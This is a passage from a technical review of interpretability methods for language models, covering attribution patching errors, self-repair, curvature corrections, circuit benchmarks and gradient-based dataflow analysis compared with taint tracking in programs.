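As mentioned earlier, signed scores can also cancel when averaged over prompts. If patching a head changes the metric by +2 on one pair and by −2 on another, its average effect is 0. Kramár and colleagues measure this with a *cancellation ratio*:

$$1 - \frac{\big|\sum \Delta_c\big|}{\sum |\Delta_c|}$$

Both sums run over the prompt pairs. The ratio is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. For effects of +3, +1, −1 and −1, it is $1 - 2/6$, or 0.67. Kramár and colleagues found that this kind of cancellation was frequent on the John and Mary task.

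Cancellation across prompts magnifies errors just as cancellation across routes does. Averaging +1.00 and −0.95 gives 0.025, and a 5% overestimate of the negative effect reduces the average to 0.00125. If we take absolute values first, as Kramár and colleagues do, the average is 0.975, and the same error raises it only to about 0.999.

However, the resulting score no longer estimates the average effect. The head with effects of +2 and −2 scores 2, but Kramár and colleagues formally define a component's contribution as the absolute value of its average true effect, which is 0 here. Taking absolute values also doesn't help with a component that responds to only one name, because prompts without that name still dilute its average effect.

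### When later layers compensate

Partial erasure is one reason removing an important component may change the output very little. McGrath and colleagues measured this in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, using 1,209 factual recall prompts. They replaced one attention layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts, then checked how much each later layer contributed to the logit of the model's original answer. A later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

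*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) illustrates how reduced erasure partly makes up for the loss of a component. If a component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one subtracts $0.7x$ in response, removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by $0.3x$ instead of $x$. The first component's direct effect ($x$) and indirect effect ($-0.7x$) have opposite signs, and a gradient includes both.

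Rushing and Nanda removed individual attention heads from several models on ordinary text. Compensation was common but varied greatly from token to token, and it sometimes exceeded the effect lost by removing the head. Part of it came from *layer normalization*, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so normalization amplifies what remains. They estimated that this made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, but treated the figure as a rough indication. They concluded that compensation probably has no single explanation.

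Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensation is an opposing contribution that was present all along. In each of four models, they found one or two neurons responsible for just over half of the model's verdict on whether a statement is true. They moved these neurons' activations in steps from their clean values to their values on a matching statement with the opposite truth value. At each step, they measured the contributions of 81 downstream units, such as neurons in later layers. The contributions of 68 units followed a roughly straight line, whereas a reserve component that switches on after a failure would contribute nothing new at first and then rise. Of these 68 units, 52 pushed against the original neurons and eased off as those neurons' signal weakened.

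If Ahmad and colleagues are right, the slope on the clean prompt already includes the compensation, so attribution patching would estimate the net effect correctly, apart from the magnified errors described above. But they tested only one task in detail and chose units whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments, so the two studies may have measured partly different things.

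Other evidence suggests that some components do take on a larger role. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main heads that copy the right name in the John and Mary task. The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The backups were already partly active before the removal. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that removing ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text in Pythia-410M almost completely released an existing suppression, but backup heads also responded. Cutting only the direct input from the retrieval heads to the backups did not reproduce the backups' response.

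A backup that is completely inactive presents a harder problem. Gong and colleagues prove that it can have the same activation, slope and effect when removed alone as a component that plays no role at all. No score computed from these quantities can separate the two. They also tested how well several methods ranked the eight backup heads above the other heads. They used the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head that is not one, so guessing gives 0.5:

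| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| removing one head at a time | 0.603 |
| attribution patching | 0.650 |
| AtP\* with GradDrop | 0.665 |
| change in a head's effect once the main heads are gone | 0.941 |

GradDrop hardly helps because it blocks gradients in the intact model and never removes the main heads. Gradients can still find the backup heads if one computes them both before and after removing the main heads. Gong and colleagues compared AtP\* scores this way and got an AUC of 0.938, but the method requires knowing in advance which heads to remove.

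### When attention shifts to a similar token

Compensation can also happen inside a single attention head. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. If we suppress the score of the first position, the softmax moves its weight to the second, and the output is still 1. The output also stays at 1 if we suppress only the second. If we suppress both, attention moves to the third position and the output falls to 0.

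The gradient cancels in the same way. Let $s_j$ be the attention score of position $j$, $a_j$ its weight, and $g_j$ the slope of the metric with respect to that weight. Then

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial s_j} = a_j \sum_{k \ne j} a_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

Raising the first score moves weight from the second position to the first. If the two positions have equal slopes, the gain at one cancels the loss at the other. This can happen at weights of 0.5, where the softmax is steepest, so it is a different problem from saturation. The query-key fix does not help, because it calculates the new weights exactly but still multiplies them by equal slopes. Activation patching of either score also has no effect.

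Edin and colleagues searched for such cases among the most important 1% of attention weights. They found some in every input, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on the cut-offs they used to decide whether two positions were similar.

Their method, *Gradient Interaction Modifications* (GIM), leaves the forward pass unchanged and modifies the backward pass in three places. At each softmax, it computes the gradient with flatter attention weights, obtained by dividing the scores by 2. For example, with weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 and the same values as before, the slope for the first score depends on the product of the first and third weights, which is about 0.005. Flattening changes the weights to about 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, which raises the product to 0.031. The gradient therefore keeps more of the contrast with the third position,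 which approximates the effect of suppressing both similar positions together.

GIM also treats the divisor in layer normalization as a constant, so the score leaves out the amplification of everything else. The remaining change halves the gradient at certain multiplications, such as query times key, because both factors may depend on the same component. In an example from Edin and colleagues, an input of 3 gives a query of 12 and a key of 15. Setting the input to zero lowers their product from 180 to 0, but gradient times input predicts a fall of 360. Halving the gradient gives the correct 180 here, but it is too crude when a component affects the query much more than the key.

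On a benchmark of circuits across four tasks, GIM averaged 2.13 on a measure that preserves the signs of the scores, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG. The two methods did about equally well on a measure that ranks edges by absolute score, so GIM's advantage may come from separating helpful contributions from harmful ones. The flatter softmax seems to contribute little to that advantage. In a related test, Edin and colleagues removed the tokens that GIM ranked highest and measured the damage to the prediction. On yes-or-no questions with Llama-3.2 1B, the score was 0.69 for the full method, 0.68 without the flatter softmax, 0.45 without the halving, and 0.36 without the constant divisor.

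Edin and colleagues acknowledge that a joint effect is the right thing to measure only if the change being studied would affect all the interacting scores. GIM is built on the assumption that it always does, so its attributions may not match the true effect of patching one head alone.

### Net effect or involvement

GradDrop and GIM both give up some accuracy about a component's net effect to avoid overlooking its role. The choice is between reporting the sum of a component's contributions and reporting how much it contributed in either direction. One way to measure this involvement is to add the absolute values of the contributions:

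| Contributions | Net effect | Involvement | Taint label |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1, as in $x - x$ | 0 | 2 | yes |
| +1.00 directly, −0.95 through later layers | 0.05 | 1.95 | yes |
| +0.05 directly | 0.05 | 0.05 | yes |

The net effect predicts what happens when someone patches this component alone, so a researcher who wants to know whether that single edit will change the answer can ignore contributions that cancel. Rushing and Nanda point out that finding a circuit often requires only knowing which components matter. A few components usually have much larger effects than the rest, so partial compensation rarely hides them.

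Involvement is more useful to someone who wants to describe the whole mechanism or predict what happens when several parts change. McGrath and colleagues ask whether an answer should be attributed to the layer that produces it in the intact model or to the layers that would compensate if that layer were removed. Measuring a net effect on the intact model cannot answer this question.

But involvement depends on how the analyst divides up the computation. Writing $x - x$ as $2x - 2x$ doubles the involvement from 2 to 4 without changing the function. In a transformer, the number of routes grows exponentially with depth, so involvement summed over all of them can become very large while the net effect stays small. Ahmad and colleagues cite Oskin's study of 18 models, in which contributions opposing the predicted token were typically seven times as large as those supporting it. A score based on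 involvement would therefore give most of the credit for a prediction to components that oppose it.

Keeping positive and negative contributions separate would preserve both quantities, whereas a taint label records only that there was some involvement.

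## Linearization error: when a large change does not follow the slope

Attribution patching estimates a component's effect by extending the slope at the clean activation in a straight line to the contrasting activation. The metric may curve between those two points, so the estimate can be wrong even where no slope is flat and no contributions cancel. The gap between the true effect and the straight-line estimate is the *linearization error*. Saturation is one cause, as is any other curvature in the later layers.

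### Poor estimates that still find the circuit

In 2023, Syed and colleagues compared estimated and true effects for the edges of a small model that completes docstrings, the short descriptions inside Python functions. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects ($R^2 = 0.27$), yet ranking edges by these estimates recovered the hand-derived circuits well.

Both results can hold because recovering a circuit only requires separating the edges that matter from those that don't. Suppose six edges have true effects of 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a method estimates them as 0, 0, 0, 3, 2 and 1. Any cut-off between 0 and 1 selects the right three edges, but $R^2$ is only 0.25. The estimates would mislead a researcher who wanted to know which of the three mattered most. A similar separation appeared on the John and Mary task, where only six edges outside the hand-derived circuit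 had estimates beyond ±0.25.

A slope below 1 does not by itself show that attribution patching overestimates effects, because a weak correlation also flattens a fitted line. In the six-edge example the slope is 0.5, although the estimates and the true effects have the same average. Syed and colleagues inferred from a slope of 0.531 in the docstring experiment that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. But if they fitted an ordinary least-squares line, reversing the fit to predict the estimates from the true effects would give a slope of about 0.51, which would suggest that the estimates are too small.

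Their better evidence comes from the edges with the most exaggerated scores. They moved each edge's activation gradually from its clean value to its contrasting value and plotted the metric along the way. The curves were concave, meaning the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope predicted too large a change.

### What the straight line leaves out

Zhang and Wang describe this error by keeping one more term of the Taylor expansion from which attribution patching comes:

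$$\Delta_c - \hat{\Delta}_c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta + \Phi(\delta), \qquad |\Phi(\delta)| \le \frac{L\,\|\delta\|^3}{6}$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric at the clean activation, $\Phi$ is the remainder after the curvature term, and $L$ bounds how fast the second derivatives change between the two activations. If $\delta$ doubles, the attribution patching estimate doubles, the curvature term quadruples, and the bound on the remainder grows eightfold, so the estimate is much more reliable for small changes than for large ones.

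If $M(a) = a - 0.4a^2$ and $a moves from 0 to 1, attribution patching estimates a change of 1, because the slope at 0 is 1. The true change is 0.6. The second derivative is −0.8, so the curvature term is −0.4. Adding it to the estimate gives exactly 0.6 because the function is quadratic.

Dividing the size of the curvature term by the size of the estimate gives what Zhang and Wang call the *reliability score*:

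$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H\,\delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}_c|}$$

In the example it is 0.4. Relative to the true effect, the error is 0.4/0.6, or 67%, but calculating that figure would require activation patching. A score near 1 means the curvature could double the estimate or reduce it to zero.

The score is more useful for narrowing down which components to check than for judging any one component. In Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang used it to look for estimates with a relative error above 50%. With a cut-off of 0.3, it flagged 40% of the components, with a recall of 89% and a precision of 36%. At these rates, it would flag 400 out of 1,000 components. Of those, 144 would have large errors, and the score would miss 18 other components with large errors. Picking components at random would give a precision of about 16%.

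The reliability score can flag heads whose effects attribution patching underestimates. One such head in GPT-2 Small, which detects repeated names, has a reliability score of 1.32. Its true effect on the John and Mary task is 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimates 0.174 and ranks it 27th, so a researcher checking only the top 20 would miss it. Adding the curvature term raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, but the estimate is still too low by almost half.

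### Correcting for curvature

A layer's output in GPT-2 Small has 768 coordinates at each position, so $H$ has 589,824 entries, but the correction uses only the product $H\delta$, a vector of 768 numbers. One backward pass computes the gradient, whose dot product with $\delta$ is a single number. A second backward pass from that number gives $H\delta$. In the example above, the gradient is $1 - 0.8a$, and multiplying it by $\delta = 1$ and differentiating again gives −0.8. Zhang and Wang call this the *Hessian-vector product* correction, after the usual name for $H$, the Hessian.

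When $\delta$ is large, the remainder may be larger than the curvature term, and the correction can make matters worse. The multi-step version divides the change into $K$ equal steps and measures the slope and curvature afresh at the start of each:

$$\hat{\Delta}_c^{(K)} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\nabla M(a_{k-1})\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^{\top} H(a_{k-1})\,\delta\right], \qquad a_{k-1} = a + \frac{k-1}{K}\,\delta$$

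The bound on the remainder falls with the square of $K$, so five steps make it 25 times smaller.

The attention weight $\sigma(d)$ from the two-key example shows two ways in which a single step can fail:

| Change in $d$ | Reliability score | Slope only | One-step correction | Five steps | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to −8 | 8.0 | −0.005 | −0.048 | −0.949 | −0.999 |
| 2 to −8 | 3.8 | −1.050 | −5.048 | −0.921 | −0.880 |

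At $d = 8$ the curvature is almost as small as the slope, so one correction step recovers only 5% of the change. At $d = 2$ the curve bends sharply downwards, and the correction extrapolates that bend even though an attention weight cannot fall below 0, so the uncorrected estimate is much better. The reliability score correctly flags both cases but doesn't indicate whether one correction step will fix the error.

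Zhang and Wang tested the corrections on attention heads, using the same error measure for the top five heads as in their tests of Integrated Gradients.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, John and Mary | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, John and Mary | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual questions | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
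| Pythia-410M, John and Mary | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

In Pythia-410M, correcting in a single step more than doubled the error because the change in activation was too large for a quadratic approximation. With five steps, the error fell to slightly below that of attribution patching. On factual questions, no correction helped much in any of the models. Integrated Gradients levelled off at almost the same error there, so something other than the curvature along the path may be causing the error.

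### The problem of computing it for every component

Correcting one head in isolation takes two backward passes, more computation than measuring its effect exactly with one forward pass. According to Zhang and Wang, the correction scales to large models because one product can cover all components at once. On Pythia-410M, this takes 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution patching.

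But a joint product also contains interactions. If $H_{ij}$ holds the second derivatives that link components $i$ and $j$, the correction for component $i$ becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \delta_i^{\top} H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

and only the term with $j = i$ belongs to the effect of patching $i$ alone. Take $M = ab$, with both inputs going from 0 to 1. Changing $a$ alone has no effect while $b$ is 0, and attribution patching correctly estimates 0. The joint correction adds 0.5.

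These interactions can be large. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that in Qwen3-8B, with all 1,152 heads included, the combined size of the median head's interactions was 77 times that of its own curvature. The interactions have different signs and may partly cancel, but this is not guaranteed.

### Where the curvature comes from

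Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the network's response after the patched component, so repairs such as the query-key fix and GIM are incomplete. They compared two curvatures for individual neurons with input $z$. The local curvature is $f''(z)$, the second derivative of the neuron's activation function, and the network curvature is the second derivative of the final metric with respect to $z$. Across three model families, the network curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, and the correlation between them was 0.04. Correcting the estimates with $f''(z)$ alone produced errors above 750%.

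The comparison is less damaging to local repairs than it looks. If $M'$ and $M''$ are the first and second derivatives of the metric with respect to the neuron's output, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = M'\,f''(z) + M''\,f'(z)^2$$

This formula multiplies the neuron's own bend by $M'$, which can be large or small, positive or negative. Leaving out $M'$ could by itself produce a weak correlation and a bad correction. The query-key fix does include the slope of the metric after the softmax.

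Another of their measurements suggests that the local bend matters a lot for neurons. In Pythia-410M, the median error of attribution patching was 35.2% for neuron inputs and 4.3% for neuron outputs. Only the activation function lies between the two, so it must cause most of the error for inputs. This supports Kramár and colleagues' decision to score neurons by their outputs. An attention head's output has no such function immediately after it, so the argument about later layers is more convincing for heads.

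For individual heads, GIM had larger errors than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. In GPT-2 on the John and Mary task, its error was 54.7%, three times that of attribution patching. One would expect this, because GIM is designed to measure what happens when similar components change together. But in a smaller comparison with 20 prompts on Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the error for heads from 4.4% to 2.6%, so which method is more accurate depends on the prompts and on how one measures the error.

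Zhang and Wang also tested their own implementation of AtP\*, but they describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components that move to a different region of their activation function, whereas Kramár and colleagues' GradDrop blocks gradients through one layer at a time. Their result is therefore weak evidence about the original method.

### Learning the errors from a few exact measurements

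Measuring one component exactly also reveals the error in its estimate. If other components have similar errors, knowing this error can improve their estimates too. Zhang, Zheng and Wang use this idea in their method, *Guided-AP*.

On a single prompt, it works as follows:

1. Run attribution patching on every neuron in a layer.
2. Divide the neurons into eight equal groups by the size of their estimates, and measure 64 neurons exactly, drawn evenly from the groups.
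3. Take the median of the 64 errors.
4. Use another 192 exact measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates.
5. Add the median error to the estimate of every neuron not measured.

Suppose the errors in a sample of five neurons are −0.03, −0.02, −0.02, −0.01 and 0.15. The median, −0.02, is close to the error for most neurons. The one outlier raises the mean to 0.014, so correcting by the mean would shift nearly every estimate in the wrong direction.

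The sample of neurons used to correct the estimates has to be representative. Zhang and colleagues also tried shifting the other estimates by the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates, whose errors a careful researcher would have measured anyway. This increased the error in eight of nine settings and almost doubled it on one task.

They compared Guided-AP with the obvious alternative, which is to spend the same amount of time measuring the largest estimates and leave the rest alone. In Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17% lower on the John and Mary task, 20% lower on subject–verb agreement and 26% lower on factual completion. The following figures are for the John and Mary task, with the error given as a percentage of the total size of the true effects:

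| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.29 |
| exact measurement of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.61 |
| one-step curvature correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.69 |
| five-step curvature correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169.23 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.69 |
| exact measurement of all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 125.24 |

Correcting 256 neurons in five steps took longer than measuring every neuron in the layer exactly, so curvature corrections computed one neuron at a time are hard to justify on a single prompt.

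Attribution patching's error was already small in this experiment, and Guided-AP reduced it further. Both Guided-AP and the simpler alternative found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. Guided-AP mainly improved the thousands of weaker estimates, which matter more for adding up effects than for finding the top few components.

If attribution patching repeatedly underestimates a head on one kind of task, a researcher can also use Guided-AP to measure the head's average error on some prompts and add it to the average estimate on others. The correction helps only if it has the same sign as the head's actual average error on those other prompts and is less than twice as large. For an average error of −0.10, any correction between 0 and −0.20 brings the estimate closer to the true value.

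With 1,600 exact measurements, this correction reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual completion in two Qwen models. It made the averages 52% worse for Qwen2.5 on the John and Mary task, probably because the method measured heads on prompts where their estimates were large, and their errors on those prompts were not typical. It had no clear benefit on subject–verb agreement. Where the correction helped, Zhang and colleagues project that it would take about 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as the measurements used. For shorter analyses, they found that measuring the effects with the largest estimates works better.

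### Replacing the gradient with other rules

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the single backward pass but uses it to compute a different coefficient. It multiplies the change in a component's activation by this coefficient instead of by the gradient. The coefficient comes from *layer-wise relevance propagation*, an older method that divides a network's output score among its inputs, layer by layer, with rules designed to keep the total constant.

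In a transformer, most of the rules amount to treating part of an operation as a constant:

| Operation | Rule |
|---|---|
| layer normalization | hold the divisor constant |
| attention | hold the attention weights constant |
| activation function, such as $x\,\Phi(x)$ | hold $\Phi(x)$ constant |
| multiplication of two signals | give each half of the gradient |

The two rules for normalization and multiplication resemble parts of GIM. For the common activation function $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, RelP uses $\Phi(x)$ in place of the slope. At $x = -0.75$, the slope is only 0.0008, but $\Phi(x)$ is 0.227. If the contrasting prompt changes $x$ to 0, the output rises by 0.170. The gradient predicts 0.0006, while RelP gives exactly 0.170. If $x$ changes to 2 instead, the output rises by 2.12. RelP's prediction of 0.62 is much closer than the gradient's 0.002,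 but the rule is exact only when $x$ changes to zero.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with activation patching on 100 pairs of John and Mary prompts in eight models. The most striking difference was for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. A few very large effects can dominate a correlation, and attribution patching is known to do badly on GPT-2's first MLP layer, so that layer alone may account for much of the difference. Correlation also ignores scale, so RelP could estimate every effect at twice its true size and still score 1.

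The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. RelP holds attention weights constant, so no score passes back through queries and keys, and a component's score excludes its effect on where a later head attends. This is much like a taint policy that ignores the label on an address. Unlike a gradient, RelP also requires someone to choose suitable rules for each architecture.

### Better estimates and better circuits

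More accurate scores for single components do not necessarily produce better circuits. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark to compare methods on the same tasks, models and contrasting prompts. Each method ranks the edges of a model, and the benchmark builds circuits from the top 0.1% of edges, the top 0.2%, and so on up to the full model. It then plots faithfulness against circuit size and calculates two numbers:

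$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

Here $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a fraction $k$ of the edges. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task better, and it can exceed 1 if a circuit leaves out components that oppose the right answer. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is lower for circuits that behave more like the full model, including its weaknesses, and 0 is the best score. If faithfulness were 1.2 at every size, CPR would be 1.2, better than the full model, but CMD would be 0.2.

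Some of the CMD scores were surprising:

| Ranking method | GPT-2, John and Mary | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, John and Mary | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| exact activation patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

EAP-IG did best on average across the benchmark. In Qwen, exact activation patching did much worse than the methods that approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it takes so long, and the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many.

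Results from Zhang and Wang favor the first explanation. They computed the five-step correction separately for each edge, which approximates the isolated effects that exact patching measures. On the John and Mary task in Qwen, the resulting circuits had a CMD of 0.018, slightly better than EAP-IG. If isolated effects were poor at identifying circuits in this model, these circuits should have scored badly too. The setups were not identical, though, since edge attribution patching scored 0.04 in their experiment and 0.15 in the original.

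Their five-step scores beat both edge attribution patching and EAP-IG on CPR and CMD in five of six combinations of model and task. The exception was Gemma-2-2B on the John and Mary task, where EAP-IG's CPR was 3.29 and theirs was 2.15. Better estimates of single edges therefore usually improved CPR and CMD.

Researchers later competed on the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked particularly well for finding circuits. Neither strategy requires estimating any single effect more accurately.

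### Checking the top candidates and the rest

A researcher can still run activation patching on the top-ranked components, whatever method produced the scores. Kramár and colleagues call this *verification*. It leaves the components below the researcher's stopping point untested, so they developed a statistical test for those based on patching random subsets, one of the alternatives they had compared with attribution patching. Each subset requires one forward pass but provides some information about every component. For a component $c$, let $m_+$ be the average effect of the subsets that include it and $m_-$ the average effect of those that don't. If effects roughly add up, the difference $m_+ - m_-$ estimates the effect of $c$.

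To test whether $c$ could have an effect as large as some threshold $\theta$, they compute

$$t_c = \frac{\theta - |m_+ - m_-|}{s_c}$$

where $s_c$ is the standard error of the difference. A large $t_c$ makes an effect of size $\theta$ implausible. Suppose the difference is 0.02 and the standard error is 0.03. With many samples, 99% confidence requires $t_c$ to be at least 2.33, so the test can rule out effects above $0.02 + 2.33 \times 0.03 = 0.09$. Four times as many subsets would halve the standard error and, if the difference stayed the same, lower the limit to 0.055. The limit for the whole set of unverified components is the highest limit for any one of them.

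Kramár and colleagues tried this on Pythia-12B after setting aside the 1,024 components that AtP\* ranked highest. On a single pair of prompts, they fairly soon found the largest component that AtP\* had missed. Over a set of many pairs, AtP\* had missed no large component, and the limit kept falling as they patched more subsets. With many pairs, the test takes relatively little compute because each subset can use a different pair, while verifying 1,024 components takes 1,024 forward passes for every pair.

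The test assumes that effects are roughly additive, so strong interactions can bias it. Its limit applies only to the effects of patching components one at a time. A completely inactive backup head has a true effect of zero, so it could pass the test even if the model would depend on it after losing another head.

How much to check depends on the purpose. Kramár and colleagues recommend adding the subset test when missing a component would matter, and they accept that some users can skip even verification if neither kind of error is a serious concern. For neuron outputs, they suggest ordinary attribution patching without any fix when there are many prompt pairs. A straight-line estimate is less necessary for whole layers, which are usually few enough to patch exactly, and less likely to be accurate, because layers change by larger amounts.

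## Gradients in place of taint labels in ordinary programs

In a transformer, taint labels spread to everything, so they are hardly an alternative to gradients. In an ordinary program both methods can give useful answers, and Ryan and colleagues compared them on the same software. They replaced each taint label with a number, the slope of the current value with respect to one byte of the input, and called the method *proximal gradient analysis*. They had to redefine the slope because most programs don't have one in the usual sense.

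### Why the usual derivative fails

A derivative describes what happens as a change shrinks towards zero, but most values in a program are integers, which cannot change by less than 1. This hardly matters for addition, subtraction and multiplication, because one can treat the integers as real numbers and use the ordinary rules of differentiation.

Other operations have less useful gradients. Integer division discards the remainder, so `x / 100` gives 2 for every `x` from 200 to 299 and then jumps to 3. The bitwise operation `x & 4` keeps the binary digit worth 4 and clears the others, so it gives 0 for `x` from 0 to 3, 4 for `x` from 4 to 7, and 0 again from 8 to 11. Treated as functions of a real number, both have a slope of zero on the flat stretches and no slope at the jumps. The chain rule multiplies slopes, so a zero slope at one such operation makes the gradient zero along every path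 through it.

### Sampling around each operation

The substitute comes from a branch of optimization that deals with functions that have kinks and jumps. Its basic tool, the *proximal operator*, looks for a nearby point where the function is lower and charges a penalty for distance:

$$\text{prox}_f(x) = \arg\min_y \left[ f(y) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-y)^2 \right]$$

At `x` = 5, `x & 4` equals 4. The method looks for the point with the lowest total of the result plus a penalty of half the squared distance from 5. Staying at 5 gives a total of 4. Moving to 3 lowers the result to 0 and adds a penalty of ½ × 2², for a total of 2, which is the lowest. Between 3 and 5 the result rises by 4 over a distance of 2, so the slope is 2, while the ordinary derivative is 0. In a talk on the method, *Quantifying Dataflow Analysis with Gradients in LLVM*, the same researchers explain that they limit the search to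 a bounded region to keep the computation manageable.

The tool applies this at each awkward operation, trying a few nearby inputs, and uses the chain rule to join the results to the ordinary derivatives of the other operations. The steps it tries have to match the changes that the source can actually cause. Consider two short programs that differ only in the first line:

```
u = 2 * x          u = 4 * x
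y = u % 4          y = u % 4
```

The `%` operator gives the remainder after division. Suppose `x` is 1 and we lower it to 0:

| First line | Change in `u` | Change in `y` | Derivative of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| `u = 2 * x` | 2 to 0 | 2 to 0 | 1 |
| `u = 4 * x` | 4 to 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 |

In the program on the right, `y` is 0 for every `x`, and the derivative of 0 correctly reports no flow. A taint tracker labels `y` in both. (Raising `x` to 2 in the program on the left would give a derivative of −1 instead of 1. The sign depends on the step, but either value reports a flow.)

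The sizes of the slopes matter even though the final question is only whether a flow exists. *Binary gradients* record only whether a slope is zero, so they are the same for the doubling and the quadrupling. If the tool then changed `u` by 1, the remainder would change in both programs, and the tool would report a false flow in the second. Ryan and colleagues credit the composition of gradients with removing many of the errors that build up in taint tracking.

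Sampling each operation separately can also create false flows. With integer division, the expression `4 * (x / 4) + x % 4 - x` is always 0. At `x` = 4, the remainder is already at its minimum, so the proximal rule gives it a slope of 0. For the division, the rule moves `x` to 3, which lowers the quotient and gives a slope of 1. The total slope is 4 + 0 − 1 = 3, because the rule used different steps for the two operations and their contributions no longer cancel.

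### Seven programs, two methods

Ryan and colleagues built their tool by modifying DataFlowSanitizer, a taint tracker in the LLVM compiler toolkit. DataFlowSanitizer adds instructions to the program at compile time and keeps a label in shadow memory for each value. In the modified tool, the label points to an entry in a table of gradients. Because the two tools share most of their implementation, differences in their accuracy should come mainly from the propagation rules.

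The test covered seven real programs that parse files, with the bytes of the input file as sources and branch conditions as sinks. To find out which flows were real, the researchers changed each byte in ten ways and checked which branch conditions changed, counting only runs that followed the same execution path as the original.

For `djpeg`, which decompresses JPEG images, the results were as follows. The last two columns convert precision and recall into numbers of flows.

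| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Real flows found, out of 100 | False flows reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataFlowSanitizer | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 100 | 355 |
| proximal gradient analysis | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 83 | 55 |

For every 100 real flows, gradients removed about 300 false ones and lost 17 real ones. Precision rose and recall fell in all seven programs. F1 improved by 20 points on average and by up to 33. Ryan and colleagues give these gains as percentages, but they are differences between F1 scores. The F1 score for `djpeg` nearly doubled.

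Whether this is an improvement depends on the task. Missing 17 real flows to eliminate 300 false ones is worthwhile when choosing which bytes of a file to alter in a search for bugs. It is much harder to justify in an attack detector, which would miss 17% of real flows.

The reference also favors gradients somewhat. A byte has 255 other possible values, and the researchers tried ten. If a branch condition responds to only one of the 255, ten values drawn at random would miss it 96% of the time, and a correct taint label for that dependence would then count as a false positive. DataFlowSanitizer's true precision is therefore probably higher than the measured value, though I don't expect rare dependences to account for most of the 355 false flows.

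The published F1 scores understate how well libdft, an older tracker that works on compiled programs, performed. On four of the five programs where libdft ran, its F1 score is only half of what its published precision and recall imply.

A much later experiment found the same pattern in taint tracking. *Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories* (2026) used a dynamic taint check to screen automatic repairs to Python programs. On 495 cases, scored against provisional labels, the check had a recall of 100% and a precision of 42.64%, or 165 correct warnings and 222 false ones. Many of the false warnings arose because the check rejects any input it cannot establish as independent.

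### What it costs to track one byte at a time

Gradients added less than 5% to the overhead of taint tracking on average. In the worst cases, they added 21.5% to running time and 21.7% to memory use. These figures are for a single run, and the experiment used one run per source byte, so a file of 5,000 bytes takes 5,000 runs. A backward pass would cover all the bytes at once for a given sink. But the sampled steps depend on earlier parts of the computation, as in the remainder example, so it is natural to work forwards from the source.

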